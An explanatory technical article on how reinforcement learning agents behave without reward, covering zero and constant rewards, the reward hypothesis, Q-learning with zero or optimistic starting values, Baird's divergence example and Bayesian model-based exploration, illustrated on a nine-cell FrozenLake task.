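# Reinforcement learning without reward: Q-learning, Bayesian model-based agents and agents that act on preferences

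## What does it mean to give a reinforcement learning agent no reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation and chooses an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new situation. Over many rounds, it adjusts its choices to maximize the total reward. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs and robots, and more recently to refine large language models.

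The reward fully specifies a reinforcement learning agent's task. A chess program that receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss has no other indication of its goal, so removing the reward seems to remove the task. Some researchers still run such agents without reward, to study exploration by itself or to compare reward-driven agents with agents that follow another principle. Others do so because they don't yet know which reward they will want. How the agents then behave depends on their design and on what "no reward" means, since people use the phrase for several different situations.

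### A frozen lake with nine cells

A very small test problem is enough to show most of what matters. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, compared three kinds of agent on a reduced version of FrozenLake, a practice task from the OpenAI Gym collection of test environments. The agent stands on a frozen lake and has to fetch a Frisbee without falling through a hole in the ice. The lake is a 3×3 grid, with cells numbered by rows:

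| 1 (start) | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 (goal or hole) |
| 7 | 8 (hole or goal) | 9 |

Either the goal, where the Frisbee lies, is in cell 6 and the hole is in cell 8, or the other way round. The agent does not know which at the start. Every attempt, or episode, begins in cell 1. The agent can move one cell left, right, up or down, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It may revisit cells, but the episode ends when it enters the goal or the hole, or after 15 moves. The goal and the hole are both three moves from the start. No agent ever reaches cell 9, because it borders only cells 6 and 8.

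Sajid and colleagues gave an agent a score of 100 for each episode in which it reached the goal, a Frisbee. They used this score to measure performance, whereas the agent learns from its reward. An agent whose rewards are all zero can therefore still score 100 if it reaches the Frisbee by chance.

### States, policies and values

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, in five parts. The first two are a set of states and a set of actions. The third is a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The fourth is a reward function $r(s,a)$, which gives the number the agent receives for taking that action in that state. The last is a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1. The agent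 multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in reinforcement learning it usually assigns to each state a probability for each action. (Active inference, the framework behind the third kind of agent in the comparison, uses the same word for a sequence of actions.) The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows $\pi$:

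$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same sum for an agent that first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state, and every finite problem of this kind has at least one.

Suppose the goal on the lake is in cell 6, entering it yields a reward of 100, everything else yields 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent in cell 3 gets 100 immediately by moving down, so that action has a Q-value of 100. The best route from the start takes three moves, and moving right from there has a Q-value of $0.9^2 \times 100 = 81$. Moving left from the start bumps into the wall and wastes a step, so its Q-value is 72.9. An agent that knows these Q-values needs no map, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each cell.

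Agents differ in how they arrive at these numbers. Model-based agents estimate the transitions and rewards from experience, then plan with the estimated model. Model-free agents learn values or policies directly. The best-known example is Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each Q-value. Chen and colleagues say an advantage of model-based agents is that they can often reuse a learned model for a new task without collecting more data. This advantage becomes large without reward, because an agent can still learn the layout of the lake.

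### Every policy is optimal

Now set every reward to zero. Each term in the sum above is zero, so the value of every state is zero under every policy. The same follows from the closed form that Chen and colleagues derive, in which $P_\pi$ holds the transition probabilities under the policy, $r_\pi$ the expected rewards and $I$ is the identity matrix:

$$V^{\pi} = (I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} r_{\pi}$$

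The policy affects both the matrix and the rewards in this formula, but any matrix multiplied by a vector of zeros gives zeros. All policies therefore have the same value, so all of them are optimal, including walking straight to the Frisbee, walking straight into the hole, and bumping into the left-hand wall fifteen times.

Every action therefore satisfies the objective equally well. A running program must still output some action, which depends on its starting estimates, its rule for breaking ties and any random exploration its designer built in. Any pattern in the agent's behaviour comes from these details, not from the goal of maximising reward.

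Policies can be ranked by value even when the reward is very small, but not when it is exactly zero. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number multiplies all values by that number, so their order stays the same. A reward of one millionth for the Frisbee would therefore give the same best policies as a reward of 100, although an agent that learns from noisy data might take far longer to find them.

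### A constant reward is not always neutral

Giving every action the same reward of −1 or +1 selects no behaviour, just as a reward of zero does, if the task never ends or if every episode lasts the same fixed number of steps. In a task that never ends, a constant reward $c$ gives every state the value $c/(1-\gamma)$ under every policy. At −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, that value is −10 everywhere, so no policy beats another.

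The lake is different because the agent can end the episode early. If every move gives a reward of −1, without discounting, an agent that wanders until the time limit collects −15, and one that walks directly to cell 6 or cell 8 collects −3. The agent will therefore go to the nearest ending, and because the hole and the Frisbee give the same reward, it will go to one as readily as the other. If every move gives +1 instead, walking directly to either ending collects 3 and wandering until the time limit collects 15, so the agent avoids both the hole and the Frisbee.

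This is because theorists commonly treat the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where the reward is always zero. A "constant" reward of −1 is therefore −1 before the end and 0 after it, so the agent prefers to end the episode sooner. Zero is the only constant reward that stays the same after the episode ends, so it is neutral in every kind of task.

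*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traces a fault in imitation learning to the convention of giving the absorbing state zero reward. In the methods it examines, a classifier learns to tell an expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent is rewarded for moves that look like the expert's. One common formula for that reward can never be negative. In the paper's example, an expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. An agent that steps back once from the second state collects the reward for the opening move twice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this detour gives more total discounted reward unless the reward for the opening move is less than about 2% of the reward for the final move. By the paper's calculation, a fully trained classifier would make it about 63%, so the agent has reason to loop instead of finishing. A formula that is always negative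 has the opposite bias and pushes agents to finish early in tasks where they ought to survive. The paper's remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state as well, instead of leaving it at zero by default.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for such algorithms, includes two that isolate the effect. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or go to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes early does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task, regardless of what it has learned. Removing the reward from an environment where episodes can end early therefore requires setting the constant to zero.

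### The reward hypothesis

To many people in the field, "reinforcement learning without reward" sounds like a contradiction because of the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004 and repeats with Andrew Barto in their standard textbook. It holds that any goal or purpose can be adequately described as maximizing the expected total of a reward, a single number that the agent receives at each step. If so, an agent with no reward has no goal. Sajid and colleagues press the point by asking which behaviours one would be reinforcing.

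Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a preference relation over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. Their theorem is that a reward depending only on the latest observation and action can express the preferences exactly when five axioms hold:

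- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step in front of two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

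In discussing the completeness axiom, Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana has made a judgement, while someone who cannot compare justice with mercy has not. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all five axioms and expresses complete indifference, since it makes every history equally good. It is therefore a valid goal under the theorem, though an empty one. No reward function can express the absence of any comparison. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this among the restrictions that designers accept, often without noticing, when they write a goal as a reward.

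The preferences determine the reward only up to a positive scale factor. Doubling every reward leaves the goal unchanged, but adding 1 to every reward can change it, because histories can differ in length and a longer history collects the added 1 more often. The −1 and +1 versions of the lake are an example of this problem.

There is still disagreement over whether the theorem's axioms suit every goal worth having. But even *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which looks to evolution for a kind of goal-directedness that reward maximisation was not meant to capture, accepts that the theorem settles the hypothesis on its own terms. For an agent without reward, the practical consequence is narrower than the apparent contradiction suggests. Its objective is empty, but it can still hold information in memory, and it may be acting for somebody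 who does have a goal.

### Four situations with the same name

Suppose a researcher puts an agent on the lake and reports that it had no reward. The report could describe at least four arrangements.

The agent may know that all rewards are zero. Chen and colleagues assume for simplicity that the learner knows the reward function in advance. If that function is zero everywhere, the agent can work out before its first move that its actions won't affect its reward, so as a reward maximiser it has no reason to learn anything.

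The rewards may also be zero without the agent being certain of it. The Bayesian agent of Sajid and colleagues starts with a probability distribution over where the reward is. As long as it thinks that cell 6 or cell 8 might hold a reward, it has a reason to go there and look, and each zero it receives is evidence. An agent that knows the rewards are zero has no grounds for acting, although its environment is identical and only its beliefs differ.

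In another arrangement, the designer withholds the reward until later. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) covers agents that gather data without any reward and must then plan for whichever reward function they are given. While gathering data, the agent receives states but no reward value, not even zero. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues point out that designers often revise reward functions by trial and error until the behaviour looks right, and that learning afresh each time wastes a lot of data.

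A missing reward differs from a reward of zero, as work on "monitored" decision processes shows. In these models the environment always generates a reward, but a monitor decides whether the agent sees it. When the agent does not see the reward, it gets a special symbol, ⊥, instead of a number. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves the room. The task has not changed, since the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. In one example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the best policy is to walk to the rewarding cell with the monitor switched off, so the agent earns a reward it never sees. The same paper distinguishes unobserved reward from sparse reward, where most rewards are zero but the agent sees every one of them.

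If an agent recorded ⊥ as 0 and every visible move on the lake gave a reward of −1, it would learn to prefer the moves whose rewards it could not see, however bad they were. Kazemipour and colleagues instead have their agent assume that a reward has the worst possible value if the agent has tried long enough to observe it and never has. They also have to assume that the monitor is truthful, which rules out a monitor that always reports 0, because no agent could tell such a monitor from a world without reward.

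In the last arrangement, the agent still observes the reward, but nothing in its objective refers to it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes and disputes a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton that defines a reward as "a special scalar observation". Without its special role, the reward is just a number the agent sees. Active inference treats it this way, as one observation among others, and the designer may or may not give the agent a preference for a high score. With flat preferences, the agent can observe that it has found the Frisbee, but it doesn't prefer that outcome to any other.

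Sajid and colleagues removed reward in two of these senses. For Q-learning and the Bayesian agent, they changed the environment by setting the rewards for the goal, the hole and the plain ice to zero. For the active inference agent, they changed the agent itself by flattening its preferences, and they acknowledge that the two changes are not exactly equivalent. An active inference agent with flat preferences still receives a positive score at the goal and a negative one at the hole, so it can learn from a single visit which is which, whereas an agent whose rewards are all zero receives the same score in both places.

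## What does Q-learning do when every reward is zero?

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one Q-value for each action in each state. On the lake, 24 entries matter: four moves in each of the six cells where the agent can still act. After every move, the agent corrects the entry for the action it has just taken:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

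Here $s'$ is the state the agent lands in. The new estimate is the reward $r$ plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. If the move ends the episode, the new estimate is just the reward.

Sajid and colleagues gave their Q-learning agents a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose every entry in the table starts at zero and the Frisbee, in cell 6, is worth 100. The first time the agent moves down from cell 3, the entry for that move goes from 0 to 50. If the agent later moves right from cell 2 into cell 3, the entry for that move rises to half of 0.99 × 50, or 24.75, even though that move brought no reward. The reward spreads backwards from the goal like this until high values mark a path from the start.

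### A table of zeros never changes

With the reward set to zero, the update becomes

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If every entry is zero, both terms on the right are zero, and so is the new entry. The update leaves the table unchanged, so every later update does too, whatever the learning rate, discount factor or sequence of moves.

The table is also correct, because every policy has a value of zero in this environment. An agent that starts with zeros has the true Q-values before its first move, and since Q-learning learns only these values, it has nothing left to learn. The agent observes which cell each move leads to, but the update uses that cell only to look up its best Q-value, which is always zero. The table therefore contains no information about the walls or the two places where episodes end, and the agent's experience is lost unless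 the designer also stores the transitions.

### Ties and random moves

Because the four Q-values in every cell are equal, the agent's tie-breaking rule decides each move. Many programs take the first of several equal entries. If the list runs left, right, down, up, the agent pushes against the left-hand wall from cell 1 until the time limit. If "right" comes first, it walks to cell 3 and pushes against the wall there. With "down" first it gets stuck the same way in cell 7, and with "up" first it never leaves the start. None of these agents reaches the Frisbee or the hole.

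If Q-learning breaks ties at random, the agent takes a random walk, with all four moves equally likely at every step. On a lake this small, it would take 11 moves on average to reach cell 6 or cell 8 if there were no time limit. With the limit of 15 moves, about 79% of episodes end in one of these cells, and by symmetry half of those end at the Frisbee. The agent would therefore score about 39 out of 100 without learning anything. The Q-learning agent of Sajid and colleagues scored zero without reward, which fits breaking ties in a fixed order rather than at random.

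Designers usually add some randomness to the agent's choices. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) class this rule as "blind" exploration, because nothing the agent has experienced guides its random moves. They note that an agent following the rule forever will try every action in every state infinitely often, but that it may dither, since one random move can undo the last.

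That weakness is severe when the greedy part of the rule is only a tie-breaking order. If ε is 0.1, the agent that prefers "left" makes each of the other three moves with a probability of 2.5% at any step. Whenever it strays from the left-hand column, its next move will probably bring it back. Fewer than one episode in a hundred ends before the time limit. Amin and colleagues describe a variant that replaces single random moves with runs of the same action, which carries the agent further before it turns round. Sajid and colleagues also tested an agent whose ε starts at 1 and decays to 0. Without reward and with a table of zeros, such an agent learns nothing, and its behaviour shifts from random moves to always following the tie-breaking order.

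### Starting values other than zero

When every reward is zero, Q-learning leaves its table unchanged if all the entries start at zero. With any other starting value, the entries change from the first move. Sajid and colleagues attribute their agent's behaviour to the missing reward signal, saying that the agent does not update its parameters without one, but this explanation holds only for a table that starts at zero.

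Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, worked out how. If the agent receives the same reward $r$ on every ordinary move, an endless run of such moves is worth $r/(1-\gamma)$, and that number is the dividing line for the starting values. Without reward the line is zero. For an agent with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99 that moves into a cell it has not yet acted in, the first update gives:

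| Starting value | Entry after one update | What the agent does on returning to the cell |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.995 | takes an action it has not tried there |
| 0 | 0 | follows its tie-breaking rule |
| −1 | −0.995 | takes the same action again |

When every entry in the table starts at +1, each action the agent tries ends up with a slightly lower value than the ones it hasn't tried. Matignon and colleagues call the result systematic exploration. On the lake, an agent that breaks ties in the order left, right, down, up first bumps into the left-hand wall. With a table of zeros it would keep doing so indefinitely, but here the entry for "left" drops to 0.995, so the agent moves right. It goes on trying something new in each cell and enters cell 8 on its tenth move.

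If the Q-values start at −1, trying an action raises its value slightly above the rest. After the agent bumps into the left-hand wall, "left" has the highest value in cell 1, so the agent bumps into the wall again. Matignon and colleagues call this "moving round in circles" and advise designers to avoid it.

Starting values also affect whether the agent avoids or seeks the end of an episode. A move into cell 8 ends the episode, so the new estimate for that move is exactly zero, and an entry that started at +1 falls to 0.5 in a single update. The optimistic agent will now avoid that move, whether cell 8 holds the Frisbee or the hole. An entry that started at −1 rises to −0.5, so a pessimistic agent that happens to reach an ending will try to reach it again. Subtracting 1 from every entry of the optimistic agent's table shows that it chooses exactly as an agent would if it started from zero,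 lost 0.01 on every ordinary move and lost 1 on a move that ends the episode. A nonzero starting value therefore acts like a hidden reward for as long as it influences the estimates.

How long that is can be calculated for an idealised case in which the agent updates all entries at once, in sweeps. Each new entry is half of the old one plus half of 0.99 times another entry, so no entry can end up further from zero than 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.995 times the largest value in the previous table. Writing $\|Q\|$ for that largest absolute value, one gets

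$$\|Q_{k}\| \le (1-\alpha+\alpha\gamma)^k\,\|Q_0\| = 0.995^k\,\|Q_0\|$$

The bound falls to half its starting value after about 138 sweeps and to 1% after about 920. On the lake, 138 sweeps are about 3,300 single updates. A real agent updates only the entry for the move it has just made, so entries it rarely visits keep their starting values for longer. The agent's choices depend on the order of the values, not their size, so a preference can last until the differences are too small for the computer to represent.

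Matignon and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated mouse in a 20×20 maze, where moves often ended in the wrong cell and reaching the cheese earned a reward of 1. In the first trials, mice with optimistic starting values found the cheese sooner than mice that started from zero. But after some trials they took more steps to reach it, because their starting values still pushed them to explore. Higher starting values made this effect stronger. Matignon and colleagues give no results for negative starting values because those mice took too long to reach the cheese.

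### How long until the first reward?

Until an agent finds the only reward in its environment, every reward it receives is zero, just as it would be if the environment had none. Results on how long Q-learning takes to reach its first goal therefore also describe how thoroughly it searches when there is no reward.

In the early 1990s, Steven Whitehead showed that Q-learning can behave like a random walk until it first reaches a goal, and that the average number of moves needed to reach it can grow exponentially with the number of states. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that a small change to the rewards or the starting values removes the problem. Koenig (1997) gives the full analysis in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*.

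Two artificial chains of $n$ states show how a random walk goes wrong. The agent starts at one end and the goal is at the other. In the "reset" chain, every state between the two ends has one action that leads a step forward and one that leads all the way back to the start. A random walker has to choose correctly $n-2$ times in a row, and each extra state halves its chance of doing so. In the "quicksand" chain a mistake costs only one step, but each state between the ends has two actions that lead back and one that leads forward, so the walker tends to drift away from the goal. Koenig derives the average number of moves:

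| Number of states | Reset chain: $3 \cdot 2^{n-2} - 2$ | Quicksand chain: $2^{n+1} - 3n - 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 48 |
| 10 | 766 | 2,017 |
| 20 | 786,430 | 2,097,091 |

An agent that knew the way would need 19 moves in the chains of 20 states.

One remedy is to give a reward of −1 for every move and start every Q-value at zero. The other is to keep the original rewards, 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and start every Q-value at 1. In both cases, the number of moves needed to first reach the goal grows at most in proportion to $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of states, however ties are broken. Doubling the number of states therefore multiplies the bound by eight, whereas in the reset chain it roughly squares the time a random walker takes to reach the goal.

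Both remedies work because the table changes from the first move and so records where the agent has been. But a record of visits alone is not enough. Koenig also analyses a rule that always takes the action the agent has used least often in the current state. If ties are broken unluckily, the agent keeps matching each step forward with a reset, and it needs exactly as many moves in the reset chain as the random walker needs on average. Q-learning avoids this because each update also uses the best value of the next state. An entry therefore falls when the agent has already explored what lies beyond it, and stays high when something untried is still within reach.

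Koenig also shows that the two remedies produce the same behaviour. With a learning rate of 1, which is enough when moves are deterministic, an entry that started at 1 is always a power of the discount factor, $\gamma^k$, until the agent finds the goal. If the agent with penalties does not discount, a value of $\gamma^k$ in the optimistic agent's table corresponds to $-k$ in the penalised agent's table, and both mean that the goal is at least $k$ moves away. The two agents therefore make the same moves if they break ties in the same way. In an environment with no goal, these lower bounds keep rising without limit and the optimistic entries approach zero.

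The proofs assume that the agent can reach a goal from every state. This is false in the lake, because the agent cannot climb out of the hole. The two remedies also have different effects there. A penalty of −1 per move permanently favours ending the episode quickly, even in the hole, while an optimistic starting value does not change the task, and its effect eventually fades.

Ordinary grid worlds are much easier for simple search methods than the two chains. In a companion paper on test problems, Koenig and Simmons (1996) showed that even the least-used-action rule needs at most on the order of $n^3$ moves when every move can be reversed, as in a grid without traps. They concluded that researchers cannot tell good search methods from bad ones on such grids. This is a reason for caution about results from the lake, where a random walk ends most episodes within 15 moves. Larger frozen lakes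 would be harder, because every hole near the path sends the agent back to the start, like the wrong action in the reset chain.

Q-learning can also need many more moves because it keeps a table of Q-values instead of a map. In *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), Koenig and Simmons proved that no method that starts without knowledge of the environment can beat the $n^3$ growth in the worst case. But they built an agent that tries actions in the same order as Q-learning while keeping a map and taking the shortest known route to the next untried action. This agent never does worse than Q-learning. By their formulas, Q-learning can need 62,475 moves to reach the goal in one environment with 101 states, while the agent with the map needs at most 3,974.

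### Value functions with shared weights

Large problems have too many states for a table, so designers compute Q-values from a formula with adjustable weights, usually a neural network. The weights start as small random numbers, so the initial Q-values are small random numbers too. On the lake, an untrained network might output 0.03 for "down" in cell 1 and 0.02 for "left". A greedy agent would move down, but with another random seed it might push against the wall. These preferences come only from the random initial weights, even though they look like those of a trained agent.

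When every reward is zero, each update pushes one of the network's outputs towards 0.99 times another, and only moves that end an episode have a target of exactly zero. Because many states share the same weights, correcting the value in one cell also shifts the values in others, so training does not simply erase the network's initial values. A designer can restore the behaviour of a table that starts at zero by setting the weights of the network's last layer to zero. Every output and target is then zero, so there is no error and the weights don't change.

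Agents with neural networks often succeed even when they start with nearly random moves and rewards are infrequent. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) offers an explanation. In many common test environments, an agent can find a good policy by estimating how much reward each action brings if it acts at random afterwards, and then looking ahead at most a few steps. The data needed grows exponentially with this short "effective horizon" rather than with the full length of the task. This explanation depends on random play reaching some reward. If every reward is zero, the Q-values of random play are also zero, and looking further ahead doesn't help.

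### Baird's counterexample

With a table, any nonzero values fade away when there is no reward. With shared weights they can instead grow without limit, as Leemon Baird showed in 1995 with an example in which every reward is zero. *Convergence Issues of Q Learning*, a set of seminar slides, reproduces his original version. It has six states with a single action in each, so the agent makes no choices. States 1 to 5 all lead to state 6, and state 6 leads back to itself. The true value of every state is zero. The agent computes its estimates from seven weights:

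$$V(i) = w_0 + 2w_i \quad (i = 1,\dots,5), \qquad V(6) = 2w_0 + w_6$$

The formula can represent the right answer exactly, with all the weights set to zero. Training uses each of the six transitions equally often, and each update changes a weight in proportion to the error and to the weight's coefficient in the formula for the state being updated.

Suppose that $w_6$ starts at 10 and all other weights at 1, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.01. States 1 to 5 then have an estimated value of 3, and state 6 has 12. One sweep through the transitions, with all errors computed from the old weights, goes as follows:

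1. For each of states 1 to 5, the target is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, which is 8.88 above the estimate. Each of these errors raises the shared weight $w_0$ by 0.0888, so together they raise it by 0.444.
2. For state 6, the target is also 11.88, only 0.12 below the estimate of 12. This error lowers $w_0$ by 0.0024 and $w_6$ by 0.0012.
3. The estimate for states 1 to 5 rises from 3 to about 3.80. The estimate for state 6, in which $w_0$ counts twice, rises from 12 to about 12.88.

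The estimate for state 6 has moved further from its true value of zero, although its own update pulled it down. The errors for states 1 to 5 have also grown, from 8.88 to about 8.96, because raising their estimates also raised their target. Over many sweeps the estimates alternate between positive and negative, and their size doubles on average about every 160 sweeps. Weights of zero would stay at zero, but almost any small departure from zero grows, whereas in a table it would shrink.

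This problem depends on how often training uses each transition. An agent moving through this environment would reach state 6 after one step and stay there, so nearly all of its updates would be the small downward corrections for state 6, and the estimates would fall. Baird's training scheme uses the other five states far more often than such an agent would visit them. Off-policy learning means learning about one way of behaving from data that another way produced. Q-learning does this routinely, since it estimates the value of the best actions while the agent explores with others.

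Researchers call the combination of off-policy learning, shared weights and targets based on the agent's own estimates the "deadly triad". Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, ran Q-learning with a linear formula on a later version of Baird's example, and its error grew. Q-learning converged when they computed the targets from a target network, a separate copy of the weights that changes more slowly. With this copy, raising an estimate no longer immediately raises its own target.

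How the agent explores also matters. Earlier work had shown that the weights of linear Q-learning stay bounded if the agent chooses actions with higher estimated values more often, with a carefully controlled amount of randomness. In 2026, *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* extended this result to other variants of the method. But bounded weights may not settle at the right values, and the earlier work left open whether the equation that the final weights must satisfy has only one solution. Without reward, weights of zero always satisfy it, but if there are other solutions, an agent could permanently prefer some actions to others even though all are worth nothing.

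## What does a Bayesian model-based agent do when no reward is given?

Unlike a Q-learning agent that starts with a table of zeros, a Bayesian model-based agent on the same lake keeps a record of its moves even if it never gets a reward, because it learns where each move leads as well as what reward it brings. It starts with a probability distribution over possible environments, called the prior. After each move, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the environments that made the observed outcome more likely. The updated distribution is called the posterior.

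### Learning by counting

Suppose the ice is slippery, so that moving right from cell 1 sometimes leaves the agent where it was. The agent does not know the probability that the move succeeds. A common prior for an unknown probability is the Beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of successes and failures. The agent starts with Beta(1,1), which treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each successful move adds 1 to the first count, and each slip adds 1 to the second. After 8 successful moves and 2 slips, the posterior is Beta(9,3), and the agent estimates the chance of success at 9/12, or 75%. The posterior's standard deviation measures the uncertainty in this estimate. It is about 0.12 here and would fall to about 0.04 after 80 successes and 20 slips.

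When a move can have more than two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution takes the place of the Beta, with one count for each possible next state. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, give the resulting prediction. If $\alpha_i$ is the prior count for state $i$ and $N_i$ is the number of times the move has led there, the probability that it leads there next time is

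$$\frac{\alpha_i + N_i}{\sum_j (\alpha_j + N_j)}$$

This can be slow. An agent that starts with a count of 1 for each of the nine cells needs 71 identical observations before it is 90% sure where a move leads. Dearden and colleagues therefore also describe a prior that expects only a few outcomes per move. A designer can speed up learning further by building in knowledge of the map. For example, Sajid and colleagues gave their Bayesian agent transition probabilities that already favoured the intended move. Their agent was mainly uncertain about the reward.

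None of these formulas contains a reward, so the agent can learn the layout of a lake even if it never receives one. But it learns only about the moves it makes, so what it learns depends on how it chooses them. The usual prior keeps separate counts for every action in every state, and Dearden and colleagues prove that the counts stay separate however much evidence the agent collects. An agent that pushes against the left-hand wall for ten full episodes collects 150 observations of one move and none of the other 23 that matter.

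### Planning over beliefs

To choose well, an uncertain agent has to consider how a move will change its knowledge. The Bayes-adaptive decision problem does this by making the agent's belief part of the state. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, call the combination a hyper-state. On the lake, it consists of the agent's cell and all its current counts. A move changes both, and Bayes' rule fixes the new belief $b'$ once the agent has seen the outcome. With $t$ moves left, the best expected total from cell $s$ and belief $b$ is

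$$V_t(s,b) = \max_a \Big[\bar r(s,a,b) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t-1}(s',b')\big]\Big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the reward that the agent expects under its current belief. A policy that achieves this maximum is Bayes-optimal. Because the next belief appears on the right-hand side, a move gets credit for any reward that the new knowledge will help the agent collect. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver on an unfamiliar track, who first drives and brakes a few times to find out how slippery it is, although this costs time.

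*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information as the optimal value given what the agent has learned, minus the optimal value from the same place given only its initial beliefs. For example, if the Frisbee is worth 100, the hole is worth 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, an agent that initially thinks cells 6 and 8 are equally likely to hold the Frisbee can only guess between them. With only those beliefs at the start of its last episode, it expects half of $0.9^2 \times 100$, which is 40.5. If it fell into the hole in the previous episode, it knows where the Frisbee is and expects 81, so the information from the fall is worth 40.5.

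Lidayan and colleagues use two other examples to separate useful from useless information. An agent may learn a great deal from watching television, but this has no value if none of it leads to more reward. Searching an empty part of a maze does have value when there is a reward somewhere else, because it leaves a smaller area to search. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) point out in *VariBAD* that whether exploring is worthwhile also depends heavily on how much time the agent has left to use what it finds.

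Exact planning of this kind is possible only in tiny problems. If any cell might follow any other, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count $9^{15}$ hyper-states, or about 200 trillion, at 15 moves ahead. Practical agents use approximations, which affect how they explore.

### A reward known to be zero

Now suppose the agent knows that every reward is zero but does not know the layout. With no moves left, $V_0$ is zero for every cell and belief. If $V_{t-1}$ is zero for every cell and belief, both terms in the brackets are zero for every action, so $V_t$ is zero too. The value is therefore zero for any number of moves, whatever the agent believes about the ice and the walls. In a task that never ends, the value is a discounted sum of zeros, so it is also zero.

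The value of information is the difference between two of these values, so it is also zero. An agent that knows every wall expects as much reward as one that knows none. The Bayesian agent therefore has no reason to seek or avoid informative moves, and its tie-breaking rule determines what it does, as in Q-learning with a table of zeros. It still records where its moves lead, which can help if a reward is introduced later.

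Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that most work on Bayesian model-based agents assumes that the reward function is known and only the transitions are unknown, since designers usually write the reward themselves. Such an agent will explore an unfamiliar maze thoroughly if it knows that some cell gives a reward of 100. If the designer changes that reward to zero, the agent is just as uncertain about the maze but has no reason to explore it.

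An agent that merely expects a reward of zero on average may have good reason to explore. For example, a lever might give a reward of either +1 on every pull or −1 on every pull, with equal probability, and the agent is free to leave it alone. The first pull has an expected reward of zero, but the agent can keep pulling if it gets +1 and stop if it gets −1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no time limit, this plan has an expected discounted return of 4.5. The proof above fails because the expected reward is zero under the agent's current belief but will not be zero once the first pull has changed that belief.

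Dearden and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to value information, which does not require planning over all future beliefs. The agent's uncertainty about the environment makes each Q-value uncertain, so they treat it as a random quantity $q_{s,a}$. They then ask how much the agent would gain by learning its true value, $x$. Let $a_1$ be the action with the highest expected Q-value and $a_2$ the runner-up. The knowledge helps only if it changes the agent's choice:

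$$\text{Gain}_{s,a}(x)=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}[q_{s,a_2}]-x & \text{if } a=a_1 \text{ and } x<\mathbb{E}[q_{s,a_2}]\\ x-\mathbb{E}[q_{s,a_1}] & \text{if } a\neq a_1 \text{ and } x>\mathbb{E}[q_{s,a_1}]\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The value of perfect information is the average gain over everything the agent might learn:

$$\text{VPI}(s,a)=\int \text{Gain}_{s,a}(x)\,\Pr(q_{s,a}=x)\,dx$$

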